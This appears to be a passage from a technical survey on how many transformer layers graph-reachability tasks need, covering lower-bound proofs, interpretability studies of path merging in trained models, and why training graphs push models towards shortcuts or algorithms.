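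We can think of *z*₂ as a stack of separate tables, with *w*₁ as the index of the one to use. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, then the starting value, then the query. For three tables, the order is *z*₃, *z*₂, *z*₁, *i*₀, *w*. The query is a single token, and each table entry has its own token.

A model with *L* + 1 layers can solve the task at the last token. The first layer fetches *i*₀, and each further layer looks up one table entry. The number of heads can stay constant and the width needs to grow only like a power of log *n*, where *n* is the length of the prompt. Chen and colleagues prove that one layer fewer is not enough if

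*Hdp* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

Here *d* is the width of each head. The theorem covers depths up to roughly log log *n*.

Path doubling would normally save layers, but it does not work here. A token for an entry of *z*₁ would have to look up the matching entry of *z*₂ in advance and store the result of both steps. The mask lets the token attend to *z*₂, but the right entry depends on *w*₁, and *w* comes at the end of the prompt, where the token cannot attend to it. The token could store a result for every possible value of *w*₁, but Chen and colleagues make the number of values too large.

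Without a mask, every token can read the query in one layer, and O(log *L*) layers are then enough. Moving the query to the front of the prompt should have the same effect in a masked model. The *k*-hop task doesn't have this problem, because each pointer depends only on symbols to its left. A causal mask therefore rules out doubling when the pointers depend on something that comes later, but not in general.

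The restriction also disappears if the model can use extra tokens after the query. A one-layer model that writes *L* intermediate tokens can solve the task, since each of these tokens comes after the query and can attend to the whole prompt. This was the first unconditional proof that chain of thought makes some task easier. Padding tokens after the query should help too, because the simulation by Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues could use them to run the unmasked algorithm on fresh copies of the prompt.

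Chen and colleagues prove the bound by treating the model as a conversation between *L* + 2 players, who hold the *L* tables, the starting value and the query. Each round stands for one layer. In a round, a player can question the players whose text comes earlier in the prompt. The model's width and the number of tokens the questioner holds limit the length of each reply. The earlier players then forget the question, just as earlier tokens in a masked model never receive information from later ones.

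The proof goes through the rounds one at a time. After each round, it shows that a large collection of possible earlier tables would all have produced exactly the same replies to the later players. By the last round, the player with the query cannot distinguish between many different versions of *z*_L. The possible values of *i*_(L−1) are varied enough that, for at least one value, two of these versions require different answers. The player gives the same answer for both, so one answer is wrong.

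The theorem applies only to extremely long inputs. A single head with 64 coordinates of 16 bits each has *Hdp* = 1,024. With that value, the condition holds only for prompts of at least about 10⁴⁸ tokens for one layer and 10⁷⁷⁰ for two. The result also doesn't show that long paths need logarithmic depth. The chain in this task has only *L* + 1 steps, and it is hard because the mask prevents the model from joining steps in advance.

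Similar proofs for unmasked models are unlikely to appear soon. Chen and colleagues show that if anyone proved that some task requires a constant-depth unmasked model to have size at least *n*^ε, new lower bounds for threshold circuits would follow, which would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. Proofs for masked models avoid this obstacle because the mask limits which tokens can exchange information. Yehudai and colleagues' bound for edges in both directions avoids it by packing *n*² bits of input into *n* tokens.

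Later work builds on the same conversation model. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses it to bound the width of constant-depth masked models on a task called iterated index. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, study models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation and carries a fixed-size summary from left to right. They show that *L* − 1 layers of ordinary attention cannot solve the task with *L* tables even if 2^(3*L*²) layers of linear attention follow each of them, again for a limited width and very long inputs. For three tables, two ordinary layers are not enough even with 134 million linear layers after each, whereas four ordinary layers are.

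### Other architectures

Sanford and colleagues show that several other architectures cannot match the logarithmic depth of transformers. In a graph neural network, vertices send messages only to their neighbours. By a 2019 bound of Loukas, which they restate, such a network can test whether a subgraph is connected only if *L*√*m* is at least about *N*^(1/4). Recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, read the input from left to right and keep a summary of fixed size. On the *k*-hop task they need at least *k* layers or a width of Ω(*N*/*k*⁶). Two forms of attention designed to reduce computation have similar limits. Kernel-based attention, as in Performer, replaces the table of attention scores with a product of two smaller tables, and Longformer restricts most tokens to a window around them. With fewer than *k* layers, a narrow model of either type needs almost as much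 computation as full attention when *k* is small compared with *N*. The proofs of these bounds do not rely on a conjecture, but the bounds do not cover every form of attention that reduces computation. For instance, the form in *Fast attention mechanisms* still needs only logarithmic depth.

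## Path merging found inside trained models

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to search directed graphs and examined how the models did it. They concluded that each vertex's token stores a set of reachable vertices and that the models merge these sets layer by layer. This learned operation, called path merging, resembles path doubling, although the models often merged smaller sets than they could have.

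### The task and its difficulty

Each example has a directed graph without cycles, a start vertex, and a goal vertex reachable from the start. The model must output the next vertex on a path to the goal. The input lists the edges in random order, using three tokens per edge (a marker and the two ends), and then names the start and the goal. An input of 128 tokens has room for 41 edges, and the graphs have up to 41 vertices.

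A model that writes out its path with chain of thought may still have to search within a single forward pass to avoid a wrong turn. Saparov and colleagues also posed the task as a simple proof search, replacing edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training went similarly.

They measure the difficulty of an example by its look-ahead, the number of steps a model must search from the start to be sure of its choice. Let *P* be the path from the start to the goal, and let *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on be the paths that leave the start in other directions and never meet *P* again. With |*P*| for the number of edges in *P*, the look-ahead is

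*L* = min( |*P*|, max |*S*ᵢ| )

The formula takes the smaller number because the model can identify the right branch either by following it to the goal or by following all the wrong branches to their ends. For example, suppose the chain 1→2→…→9 has a branch 3→10→11, and the model is at vertex 3 with vertex 9 as its goal. The goal is six edges away, but the wrong branch ends after two, so the look-ahead is 2.

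Saparov and colleagues generated graphs in three ways:

- The naive distribution puts the vertices in a row and draws edges to each one from one to four randomly chosen earlier vertices. The look-ahead is usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur.
- The star distribution has several chains of equal length that all leave the start, with the goal at the end of one of them.
- The balanced distribution begins with a chosen look-ahead *L*. It lays a chain of *L* edges from the start to the goal and adds wrong branches of *L* or *L* + 1 edges.

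On their own, the balanced graphs would still allow shortcuts. For instance, the start would be the only vertex without an incoming edge. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, along with extra vertices that have random connections. All look-aheads up to 20 are equally common in training. With 41 vertices, 20 is the maximum, since the start and two branches of 20 vertices each use all of them.

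The main models have six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask, so the random order of the edges does not matter. Each token starts with one coordinate for every possible vertex number and one for every possible position. The paper gives the hidden dimension as 16, but the position codes alone need 128 coordinates, so the vectors must be much wider than 16. Saparov and colleagues trained each model on 883 million examples, with new graphs throughout, and tested it on graphs it had not seen.

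The model trained on balanced graphs was at least 96% accurate at every look-ahead, including 97% at look-ahead 20. The model trained on naive graphs was 93% accurate at look-ahead 4 but only 26% accurate at look-ahead 5. The star-trained model was at least 92% accurate on balanced graphs but reached only 65% on naive ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why the training graphs matter so much.

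A fourth model, trained on balanced graphs with look-aheads of 12 or less, was still 99% accurate at a look-ahead of 13 and 96% at 14, but fell to 84% at 15, 67% at 16 and 53% at 17. Graphs with look-aheads this large have room for only two full-length branches, so guessing between them would be correct about half the time.

### Rebuilding the computation

To find out how the models choose, Saparov and colleagues reconstruct the flow of information for one input at a time. They don't need to specify an algorithm in advance, but they look for a particular one when they interpret the result.

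The researchers begin with the last layer, where the final token produces the answer. They set each of that token's attention weights once to zero and once to the largest weight in the same row, and mark the weight as important if either change clearly lowers the model's score for its original answer. They test raising the weights because in some layers a token attends to every other token except one, and the exception carries the information. They then do the same in the earlier layers, and keep the weights that affect either the answer or an important weight in the last layer.

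Saparov and colleagues next test why the model attends where it does. They replace one vertex number throughout the input with an unused number, or blank out the code for one position. They then rerun the model with the earlier layers' attention patterns frozen and check whether the match between query and key has changed. If replacing vertex 5 changes the key at some token, that token must hold information about vertex 5, and the attention head must be using it.

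Finally, they work forwards from the input. At first, each token holds only its own content and position. An attention operation counts as explainable if the two tokens involved already hold everything the operation depends on, either from the start or through earlier explainable operations. The receiving token then holds this information too. They discard operations that do not lead to the output through a chain of explainable operations. The remaining operations form a diagram of how information about the graph travelled to the final token.

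The method takes a lot of computation because the number of forward passes is proportional to the number of attention weights multiplied by the number of input features tested. An input of 128 tokens has about 98,000 attention weights across six layers. Saparov and colleagues could therefore apply the method only to their smaller models.

### Merging sets of vertices

They illustrate the algorithm by asking whether vertex 9 is reachable from vertex 1. In layer 1, each vertex's token adds a neighbour to its set, so vertex 1 has {1, 2} and vertex 2 has {2, 3}. In layer 2, vertex 1 copies the set from vertex 2 and reaches 3. In layer 3, it copies from vertex 3, whose set extends to 5. In layer 4, it copies from vertex 5, whose set extends to 9. The four layers cover eight edges, with the same joins at vertices 3 and 5 as in path doubling on the chain.

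All vertices do this at the same time. An attention head can choose which vertex to copy from by matching vertex numbers that appear in both sets, or by using positions to find vertices one step from a vertex in its own set. The model may also run the search in reverse, storing at each vertex the set of vertices that lead to it. Either way, it stores a whole set in one token's vector and doesn't need the padding that Merrill and Sabharwal's construction requires.

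Saparov and colleagues tested this hypothesis on 2,000 inputs: 100 naive graphs, plus 100 balanced graphs for each look-ahead from 1 to 19. They count an input as explained by path merging if information about every vertex on the path from start to goal reaches the final token through an unbroken series of merges. In the model trained on all balanced graphs, this was true of 97% of the naive graphs and 92% to 99% of the balanced graphs, depending on look-ahead. In an untrained control model with random weights, the method found path merging in 5% of the naive graphs, 5% of the balanced graphs with look-ahead 1, and none of the other balanced graphs.

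They also counted how many merges were maximal, meaning they joined the largest sets available at that layer. The following table shows these results alongside the models' accuracy.

| Training graphs | Look-ahead tested | Correct answers | Inputs explained | Maximal merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, up to 20 | 5 | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 12 | 99% | 97% | 81% |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 19 | 98% | 92% | 86% |
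| Balanced, up to 12 | 5 | 100% | 98% | 79% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 19 | 50% | 84% | 78% |
| Naive | 5 | 26% | 88% | 23% |
| Naive | 12 | 40% | 59% | 32% |
| Naive | 19 | 52% | 67% | 32% |

### How far the evidence goes

An input can count as explained even if the model answers it wrongly, because the criterion checks only that information about the path reached the final token through merges, not that the model then used it to choose the right neighbour. The model trained on look-aheads up to 12 was right only half the time at look-ahead 19, yet path merging explained 84% of its inputs. If the two test samples are comparable, at least a third of the inputs were explained but answered wrongly.

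The criterion also does not require doubling. A merge counts even if it adds only one vertex to a set, so a model that advanced one edge per layer could meet the criterion on short paths. Faster growth therefore needs separate evidence, and there are three pieces of it.

In the model trained on all balanced graphs, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, meaning that they joined the largest sets available. The other merges extended the reach by less than a factor of two. Saparov and colleagues point out that training did not require a higher share of maximal merges. If layer 1 finds single edges and every later layer doubles the distance, six layers cover 32 edges, which is more than any graph in the training data required.

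This may also be why the model trained on look-aheads up to 12 failed on longer searches. It seems to have learned merges that were good enough for 12 steps and happened to work for slightly more. If it had learned to merge the largest sets everywhere, six layers should have been enough for look-ahead 20.

The clearest sign of doubling comes from 100 graphs with look-ahead 9, where Saparov and colleagues recorded how far apart on the path the two vertices in each layer's merges were. In the model trained on all balanced graphs, a vertex mostly copied from the vertex one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before it in layer 3 and four steps before it in layer 4. Path doubling would use these same distances, which would give a reach of 1, 2, 4 and then 8 edges. Each vertex collected the vertices that lead to it, so Saparov and colleagues describe the search as running backwards from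 the goal.

The pattern was less clean in the model trained on look-aheads up to 12, where most merges in layers 1 and 4 ran backwards and most in layers 2 and 3 ran forwards. Saparov and colleagues suspect that the direction depends on the random starting weights, but they examined only these two models.

The third piece of evidence is the model's accuracy, which can be measured without interpreting the weights. A search that advanced one edge per layer from both the start and the goal would cover about 12 edges in six layers (a figure calculated here, not taken from the paper). The model was right 97% of the time at look-ahead 20, where guessing would give about 50%, so it must have used a faster method, unless the balanced graphs contain an unnoticed shortcut. This doesn't show that the method was doubling, because a model could also follow several stretches of the path in parallel, one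 edge per layer, and join them only at the end.

The method could miss a second algorithm or a rule of thumb operating alongside path merging, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge, because it keeps only two kinds of attention operation, merges and copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. The results also depend on the thresholds for what counts as important. An untrained model is an easy control; a model known to solve the task in some other way would better test whether the method can distinguish between algorithms.

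A more direct test would replace the set stored at one vertex with a different set and check whether the answer changes to match. Saparov and colleagues perturbed attention weights and input features, which shows that particular operations matter, but they did not swap the stored sets. No other group appears to have repeated their analysis on its own models. Path merging is therefore well supported as a description of how information moved through a few small models, but less so as a complete account of how those models chose their answers.

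### Larger graphs, larger models and written search

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs with different maximum sizes, up to about 50 vertices, using 14 random starting points for each size. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on its training data. After 236 million examples, the share of successful runs was close to zero for the largest graphs.

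Larger models did not help in the sizes tested. The experiments used graphs of up to 31 vertices and models of 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, with four runs for each size. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to how much more training was needed to reach a solution. Models with a causal mask and a more common positional encoding had the same difficulty.

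"Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search" concludes that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from models with at most 60 million parameters, and the paper acknowledges that much larger models, a gradual increase in difficulty or looped transformers might do better. Failure within 236 million examples also doesn't show that a model would never learn the task, since the six-layer models that learned to search graphs of up to 41 vertices had nearly four times as many examples.

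Writing out the search made the task easier to learn. In one experiment, the input contained the graph and the vertices that a depth-first search had visited so far, and the model had to name the next one. Models with only three layers could learn this for every graph size tried, which fits Ma and Sojoudi's proof that two layers are enough, but they still struggled more as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but no less computation overall, because each example took more computation to process.

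A seven-layer model was particularly weak at backtracking, with only 15% accuracy when the search had to return past 15 visited vertices. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited vertices during training raised accuracy to 87% but did not make larger graphs easier to learn.

In another experiment, the model first selected a visited vertex that still had an unexplored neighbour and then named that neighbour. It selected vertices well but did badly at naming neighbours on large graphs. This is surprising because naming a neighbour requires only the edges that leave one known vertex, with no search along a path.

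### Other algorithms that training has produced

Transformers learn other methods for finding paths besides path merging. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that finds paths in trees. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) studies models that find shortest paths in small undirected graphs. The two set-ups differ in almost every respect.

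| | Saparov and colleagues | Brinkmann and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | directed, no cycles, up to 41 vertices | binary trees, 16 vertices | undirected, 3 to 10 vertices |
| Output | next vertex | path from the root to a leaf | shortest path |
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Heads per layer | 1 | 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Causal mask | no | yes | yes |
| Training examples | 883 million | 150,000 | about 1 million |
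| Accuracy | 96% to 100% on balanced graphs | 99.7% | 99.42% |

In the tree model, the first layer copies the starting vertex of each edge to the token for its end, so one token holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the final token. Each later layer finds the edge that leads to the current vertex and copies that edge's starting vertex to the final token. The model climbs from the goal towards the root by one edge per layer after the first, or five edges in six layers.

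Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of the head in layer *l* with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the same vertex lay *l* − 1 edges above the goal. If the head only writes that vertex, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all of its performance.

For longer paths, the model also needs several other tokens to climb from other vertices in the tree while the final token climbs from the goal. These tokens, such as the commas between edges, carry no information that the model still needs, so they can serve as working memory, as padding tokens do in the theory. Near the end, the final token copies one of these partial paths. For example, if it holds B→C→G and another token holds A→E→B, the two join at B.

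To check that the model relies on the partial paths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of these tokens after layer 4 with contents from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a considerable effect beyond that. The experiment is close to the swap missing from Saparov and colleagues' analysis, but Brinkmann and colleagues did not select specific contents to swap in or test whether the answer moved to a predicted vertex.

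The tree model also has a fallback for when it can't find the path. The last two layers raise the scores of the current vertex's children and lower those of leaves, so the model guesses a child from which the path can continue. This rule of thumb raises average accuracy without any search, and it operates alongside a real algorithm.

Brinkmann and colleagues also use the name "path merging", but for a different mechanism from the one Saparov and colleagues describe. In Brinkmann's tree model, stretches of path grow by one edge per layer and join only near the end. Joining two equal stretches doubles the reach once, whereas path doubling doubles it in every layer.

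Trees may encourage this method because every vertex except the root has exactly one incoming edge, so a model that works backwards from the goal never has to choose between edges. Ma and Sojoudi make a similar point about theoretical work on trees, which they think largely avoids the need for genuine search. A forum post on the tree project, *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, reports that the team first tried to understand path-finding in general directed graphs and later limited itself to trees. The detailed analysis also covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training data listed them in random order.

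The models in *Spectral Journey* appear to represent each edge by a set of coordinates rather than follow paths internally. Edges close to each other in the graph seem to have similar coordinates, and the model can then choose its next step by moving to the edge nearest the target in these coordinates.

Cohen and colleagues compare the learned coordinates with a standard construction from graph theory. The construction starts from the line graph, which has one vertex for each edge of the original graph and connects two vertices if their edges share an end. It then forms a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −1/√(*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ) wherever *i* and *j* are neighbours, where *d*ᵢ is the number of neighbours of *i*. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give the coordinates. After the first layer, distances between the model's edge vectors correlated strongly with distances in these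 coordinates.

In the second layer, some heads attend to the edges at the current vertex and others to the edges at the target, as comparing the two would require. Cohen and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that picks each step by this comparison. It found the shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases, compared with 99.42% for the model. The researchers found no evidence that the model builds long paths from shorter ones, as conventional algorithms do.

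This evidence is mainly correlational. The similar scores don't show that the program and the model fail on the same graphs, and when both are right more than 99% of the time, many different methods would score about as well. Still, the model errs mostly when other paths are only slightly longer than the shortest one, as one would expect if it used approximate distances. The order in which it learned is also consistent with this. It first learned paths of a single edge and then improved on all longer paths together, whereas a model that learned to double its reach layer by layer might be expected to master shorter paths first.

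Two layers are enough here partly because the graphs are small. Ten vertices have 45 possible edges, and each token's vector has 512 coordinates, so one token could hold the entire graph. The lower bounds on depth apply only to much narrower models. It is unclear whether coordinates of this kind would work on the balanced graphs, whose edges are directed and where a wrong choice at the first fork makes the goal unreachable.

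The three studies differ in their graphs, masks, widths and amounts of training data, so comparing them does not show which difference leads a model to learn one algorithm rather than another.

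## When training finds the algorithm and when it finds a shortcut

Changing only the training graphs, while keeping the task and the model fixed, is a cleaner way to find out why a model learns one method rather than another. Ye, Fu and colleagues did this for undirected connectivity, and also analysed which graphs push training towards an algorithm and which towards a shortcut.

They first trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, in which each possible edge occurs with probability 0.08. The model receives one token per vertex, containing that vertex's row of the adjacency matrix, and has to output the full table of connected pairs. A graph counts as solved only if all 400 entries are right.

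After training on a billion graphs, the models solved nearly all new graphs of the same kind. But they solved almost none made up of two separate ten-vertex chains or two separate ten-vertex cliques (groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other). Neither more layers nor an extensive search for better training settings helped.

### A simplified transformer that triples its reach

To find the cause, Ye and colleagues study the disentangled transformer, a simplified architecture from earlier work that has attention layers but no element-wise networks. Each layer appends its result to a token's vector instead of adding it, so every intermediate result keeps its own coordinates, but the width doubles with every layer.

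Let *A* be the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal, so that every vertex counts as its own neighbour, and let *n* be the number of vertices. The vectors *h* start out as the identity matrix and *A* side by side, with one row per token. Each layer then computes

attention(*h*) = (1/*n*) · ReLU(*h W h*ᵀ) · *h*

and appends the result to *h*. The learned matrix *W* does the work of the query and key matrices, *h*ᵀ is *h* with rows and columns exchanged, and ReLU sets negative scores to 0 in place of softmax. The output is the sum of all the *n* × *n* blocks in the final *h*, and a positive entry means that two vertices are connected.

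If *W* is the identity matrix, token *i* attends to token *k* whenever their stored sets share a vertex. On the undirected line 1–2–3–4, vertex 1 starts with {1, 2} and vertex 3 with {2, 3, 4}. Both sets contain 2, so in one layer token 1 attends to token 3 and copies its set, which includes vertex 4, three edges away from vertex 1.

Each layer triples the reach because the attention formula contains *h* three times. If *h* holds the matrix power *Aᵐ*, the scores contain *Aᵐ* · *Aᵐ* = *A*²ᵐ, and multiplying by the values gives *A*³ᵐ. An entry of *Aᵐ* is positive exactly when the two corresponding vertices are at most *m* edges apart, so the reach grows from 1 to 3, 9 and 27 over successive layers. Computing the scores joins two paths and multiplying by the values adds a third, whereas the doubling constructions use attention scores only to locate a token and join two known paths per round.

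This works as described only in undirected graphs. In a directed graph, two vertices that lead to the same vertex may have no path between them. A model could still triple its reach there if each token also stored the vertices that lead to it, but Ye and colleagues do not cover this case.

They prove two theorems about the limit:

- Some disentangled transformer with *L* layers is right on every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ.
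- For any *L*-layer disentangled transformer with non-negative weights, there is a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 on which it fails, provided that *n* is at least (7/3) · 3ᴸ + 2.

They call 3ᴸ the model's capacity. On the line of 128 vertices, path doubling takes seven rounds. Five layers are enough for the model, but by then each token's vector has 8,192 coordinates.

The second proof has two cases. In the first, some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected vertices in some graph. Later layers cannot cancel this error because the weights are non-negative. Only a small part of the graph causes the error, so copying that part into a new graph with a separate chain of length 3ᴸ + 1 reproduces it. In the second case, the model never makes such an error. Tokens can then attend to each other only if their stored information overlaps, so the reach at most triples per layer, and the model misses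 the connection between the ends of the chain.

This limit does not depend on a conjecture, but it does not apply to ordinary transformers because their element-wise networks can avoid it. Yehudai and colleagues' two-layer solution to the cycle puzzle is an example.

Trained models nevertheless came close to the predicted limits. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled models on graphs with 24 vertices and three-layer models on graphs with 64, without forcing the weights to be non-negative. The two-layer models were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and the three-layer models on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. The second theorem requires at least 65 vertices for three layers, so it does not cover the 64-vertex experiment. Ordinary two-layer transformers also had a limit of 9 edges. Very distant pairs are rare in random graphs,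 so a lack of training examples may have contributed to the drop in accuracy.

### The degree shortcut

Two chains of ten vertices have diameter 9, so they are within the capacity of a two-layer model. The models that failed on them must have learned something other than the algorithm.

Vertex numbers are arbitrary, so a model should give equivalent answers if someone renumbers the graph. Ye and colleagues prove that when every layer of a disentangled transformer with non-negative weights has this property, each *n* × *n* block of *W* is a multiple of the identity matrix plus a multiple of the matrix of all 1s. For the block that compares two copies of *A*, the score is

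score(*i*, *k*) = *a* · (number of neighbours *i* and *k* share) + *b* · (degree of *i*) · (degree of *k*)

where the degree of a vertex is its number of neighbours, here including itself. The first term is the algorithm's: it is positive only if the vertices are at most two edges apart. Ye and colleagues call this part of the weights the algorithmic channel. The second term, the heuristic channel, ignores where the edges lead and gives a high score to any two vertices with many neighbours.

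This shortcut does well on random graphs, where vertices with many neighbours tend to belong to the same large component. It fails on two separate cliques, where every vertex has a high degree but half the pairs have no path between them. It also fails on two chains, where the degrees are nearly all the same and so can't be used to tell whether two vertices share a chain.

Ye and colleagues trained models with one, two and three layers from random weights, without imposing the two-part form. At all three depths, the weights converged to approximately that form.

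### What each training graph rewards

Let φ be the probability that the model assigns to a pair being connected, and let *D* be the rate at which the pair's score rises when the degree weights increase. The effect of a small increase in the degree weights on the average loss is proportional to the average over training graphs of

(sum of *D* over unconnected pairs) − (sum of *D* · (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs)

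If the result is positive, the increase makes the predictions worse and training lowers the degree weights. If it is negative, training raises them.

For a connected pair, the factor (1 − φ)/φ is 9 when φ = 0.1 and about 0.01 when φ = 0.99. A connected pair that the model has missed can therefore outweigh several unconnected ones, but it hardly counts once the model gets it right. The algorithmic channel can bring φ close to 1 for pairs within capacity, but it gives a score of 0 to any pair more than 3ᴸ edges apart. Only the degree weights can reduce the loss on those distant pairs, so training on them keeps pushing the degree weights up.

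The table shows the direction in which each type of graph pushes the weights, starting from degree weights of zero.

| Training graph | Algorithmic weights | Degree weights |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, diameter at most 3ᴸ | up | up, until the model predicts all pairs correctly |
| Disconnected, diameter at most 3ᴸ | up | down, if the unconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones |
| Connected, diameter above 3ᴸ | up, but only because of pairs within reach | up |
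| Disconnected, diameter above 3ᴸ | up, but only because of pairs within reach | up or down, depending on the balance |

Disconnected graphs are essential in training because only they penalise the shortcut. If every training graph were connected, a model could be correct on every example by always outputting yes.

Training therefore has two phases. At first the model misses most connected pairs, so both kinds of weights grow. Once it has learned the easy pairs, the remaining errors determine whether the degree weights shrink or persist. In a one-layer model trained for 10,000 steps, the first phase lasted about 200 steps.

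Ye and colleagues prove that training can remove the degree weights, but only under strong assumptions. The proof uses exact averages over all random graphs instead of samples, non-negative weights that have the two-part form from the start, and a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent then approaches weights that it would leave unchanged. If the unconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones at that point, as measured by the formula above, the degree weights must be 0.

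Ye and colleagues call this last requirement the dominance condition. It concerns the weights at the end of training and is a large part of what one would want to prove, but they do not derive it from the proportion of graphs within capacity. They also conclude that the final model reaches its full capacity of 3ᴸ, but the lemma they cite shows only that a model without degree weights never connects vertices more than 3ᴸ edges apart. A model whose attention weights were all 0 would also satisfy the lemma, and it would recognise nothing beyond single edges.

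### Removing graphs beyond capacity

As a remedy, the analysis suggests training only on graphs whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ. Ye and colleagues tested this first on one-layer disentangled models, using 4,096 random graphs with eight vertices. The degree part of the weights grew and then shrank when training included all the graphs, but it never grew much when training used only those of diameter 3 or less. With this restriction, the algorithmic part came to account for nearly 100% of the squared size of the weights.

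A few training graphs beyond the model's capacity do little harm. When Ye and colleagues varied the proportion of these graphs, the models still solved every two-chain test graph as long as the algorithmic part stayed above roughly 90%.

The remedy also worked for the ordinary two-layer transformers. When trained only on 20-vertex graphs with a diameter of at most 9, they generalised to two chains of ten vertices and did better on two cliques. These models have element-wise networks and add each layer's output to its input, so the effect does not depend on the simplified architecture. However, they still use ReLU instead of softmax for attention, and each token starts with a whole row of the adjacency matrix. A language model that reads a list of edges would first have to collect that row.

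Keeping graphs within capacity is not enough by itself. A 20-vertex graph has a diameter of at most 19 and three layers have a capacity of 27, so every such graph is within a three-layer model's capacity. Even so, adding the third layer did not fix the original failure.

Ye and colleagues found that training also needs graphs at the limit of the model's capacity. One-layer models trained on diameters up to 2 solved test chains of size 2 but not of size 3. Training on diameters up to 4 made results worse at both sizes, and a maximum of 3 gave the best balance. The models trained on diameters up to 2 probably failed at size 3 because a product of two copies of *A* already covers diameter 2, so training did not reward the model for using the third copy. Saparov and colleagues' naive graphs, which almost never required long searches, may have caused failures in the same way.

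The model's depth therefore has to match its training graphs. With too few layers, training on pairs of distant nodes favors the shortcut, and with more layers than the graphs require, the model may never learn to use each layer's full reach.

### Connectivity stored in the weights

Language models also have to reason about relations they learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. Roy and Saparov (2025) studied this case in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*. They trained each model on a single directed graph. Each input was just two vertices, and the model had to answer whether a path leads from the first to the second. They trained on almost all pairs and tested on held-out pairs.

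These four-layer models can learn coordinates for each vertex during training and compare the coordinates of the two vertices in the question, so they do not need to follow a path within a forward pass. This resembles the method that Cohen and colleagues found for shortest paths, except that the coordinates here belong to one fixed graph.

Roy and Saparov expected this to be easy for grid graphs. In a two-dimensional grid, every edge leads one step right or up, so a path leads from *u* to *v* exactly when neither of *v*'s coordinates is smaller than *u*'s. More generally, they call a graph a *k*-dimensional grid graph if *k* coordinates per vertex can determine reachability in this way. They compared grids with graphs made of separate chains.

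On two-dimensional grids with 50 to 800 vertices, accuracy was close to 100%, and wider models did better. On graphs made of ten separate chains, accuracy rose sharply with graph size, from about 60% at 50 vertices to about 80% at 100 and nearly 100% at 200 or more. The 60% and 80% figures are poor, because at least two thirds of the test pairs were unconnected, so a model that always answered no would have scored at least 67%.

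With 100 vertices, models handled one or five chains well but struggled with 10, 15 or 20. Increasing the graph to 400 vertices improved accuracy sharply, but widening the vertex embeddings from 32 to 1,024 coordinates raised the test loss on the 100-vertex graph. Five-dimensional grids of 100 vertices were also much harder than one-dimensional ones, and adding vertices again helped more than widening the model.

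Roy and Saparov explain the difference by arguing that separate chains have no simple coordinates of this kind. But two coordinates are enough. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, one can use

- A = (1, 4), B = (2, 5), C = (3, 6)
- D = (4, 1), E = (5, 2), F = (6, 3)

Both coordinates increase along each chain. From a vertex on one chain to a vertex on another, one coordinate rises and the other falls, so the rule correctly gives no path. The same arrangement works for any number of chains, so these graphs are two-dimensional grid graphs by Roy and Saparov's definition.

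The number of connected pairs may matter more. Ten chains of ten vertices contain 450 connected pairs, while a 10 × 10 grid contains 2,925 and even the 50-vertex grid has 727. Ten chains of 20 vertices contain 1,900, and the models succeeded at that size. Roy and Saparov likewise attribute the improvement on larger graphs to more examples.

The number of connected pairs cannot fully explain how well models did, however. The five-dimensional grid of 100 vertices has 1,418 connected pairs, nearly twice as many as the two-dimensional grid of 50 vertices, yet models did much worse on it. Both the amount of data and the shape of the graph seem to affect whether training finds useful coordinates. Neither result is relevant to how many layers a model needs for graphs in its prompt.

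### Tests at a fixed depth

Earlier experiments by Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues show that transformers can learn connectivity well on GraphQA, a standard benchmark of questions about graphs. They compared transformers with graph neural networks, and the table shows the accuracy on connectivity.

| Model | 1,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 83.8% | 83.8% |
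| Message-passing network | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Graph isomorphism network | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Transformer, 60 million parameters, trained from scratch | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| Transformer, 11 billion parameters, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 98.4% | – |

The small transformer overtook the best graph network, whose design already suits the task, once it had more training examples. This fits the theory that attention handles long-range connections better than messages between neighbours. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues also report that transformers did better on other long-range tasks, while graph networks did better on local tasks with few examples. But the comparison varies architecture and amount of data, not depth, so it does not test whether the required number of layers grows logarithmically. An average accuracy of 98% also does not show whether the model would pass a test such as two separate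 chains.

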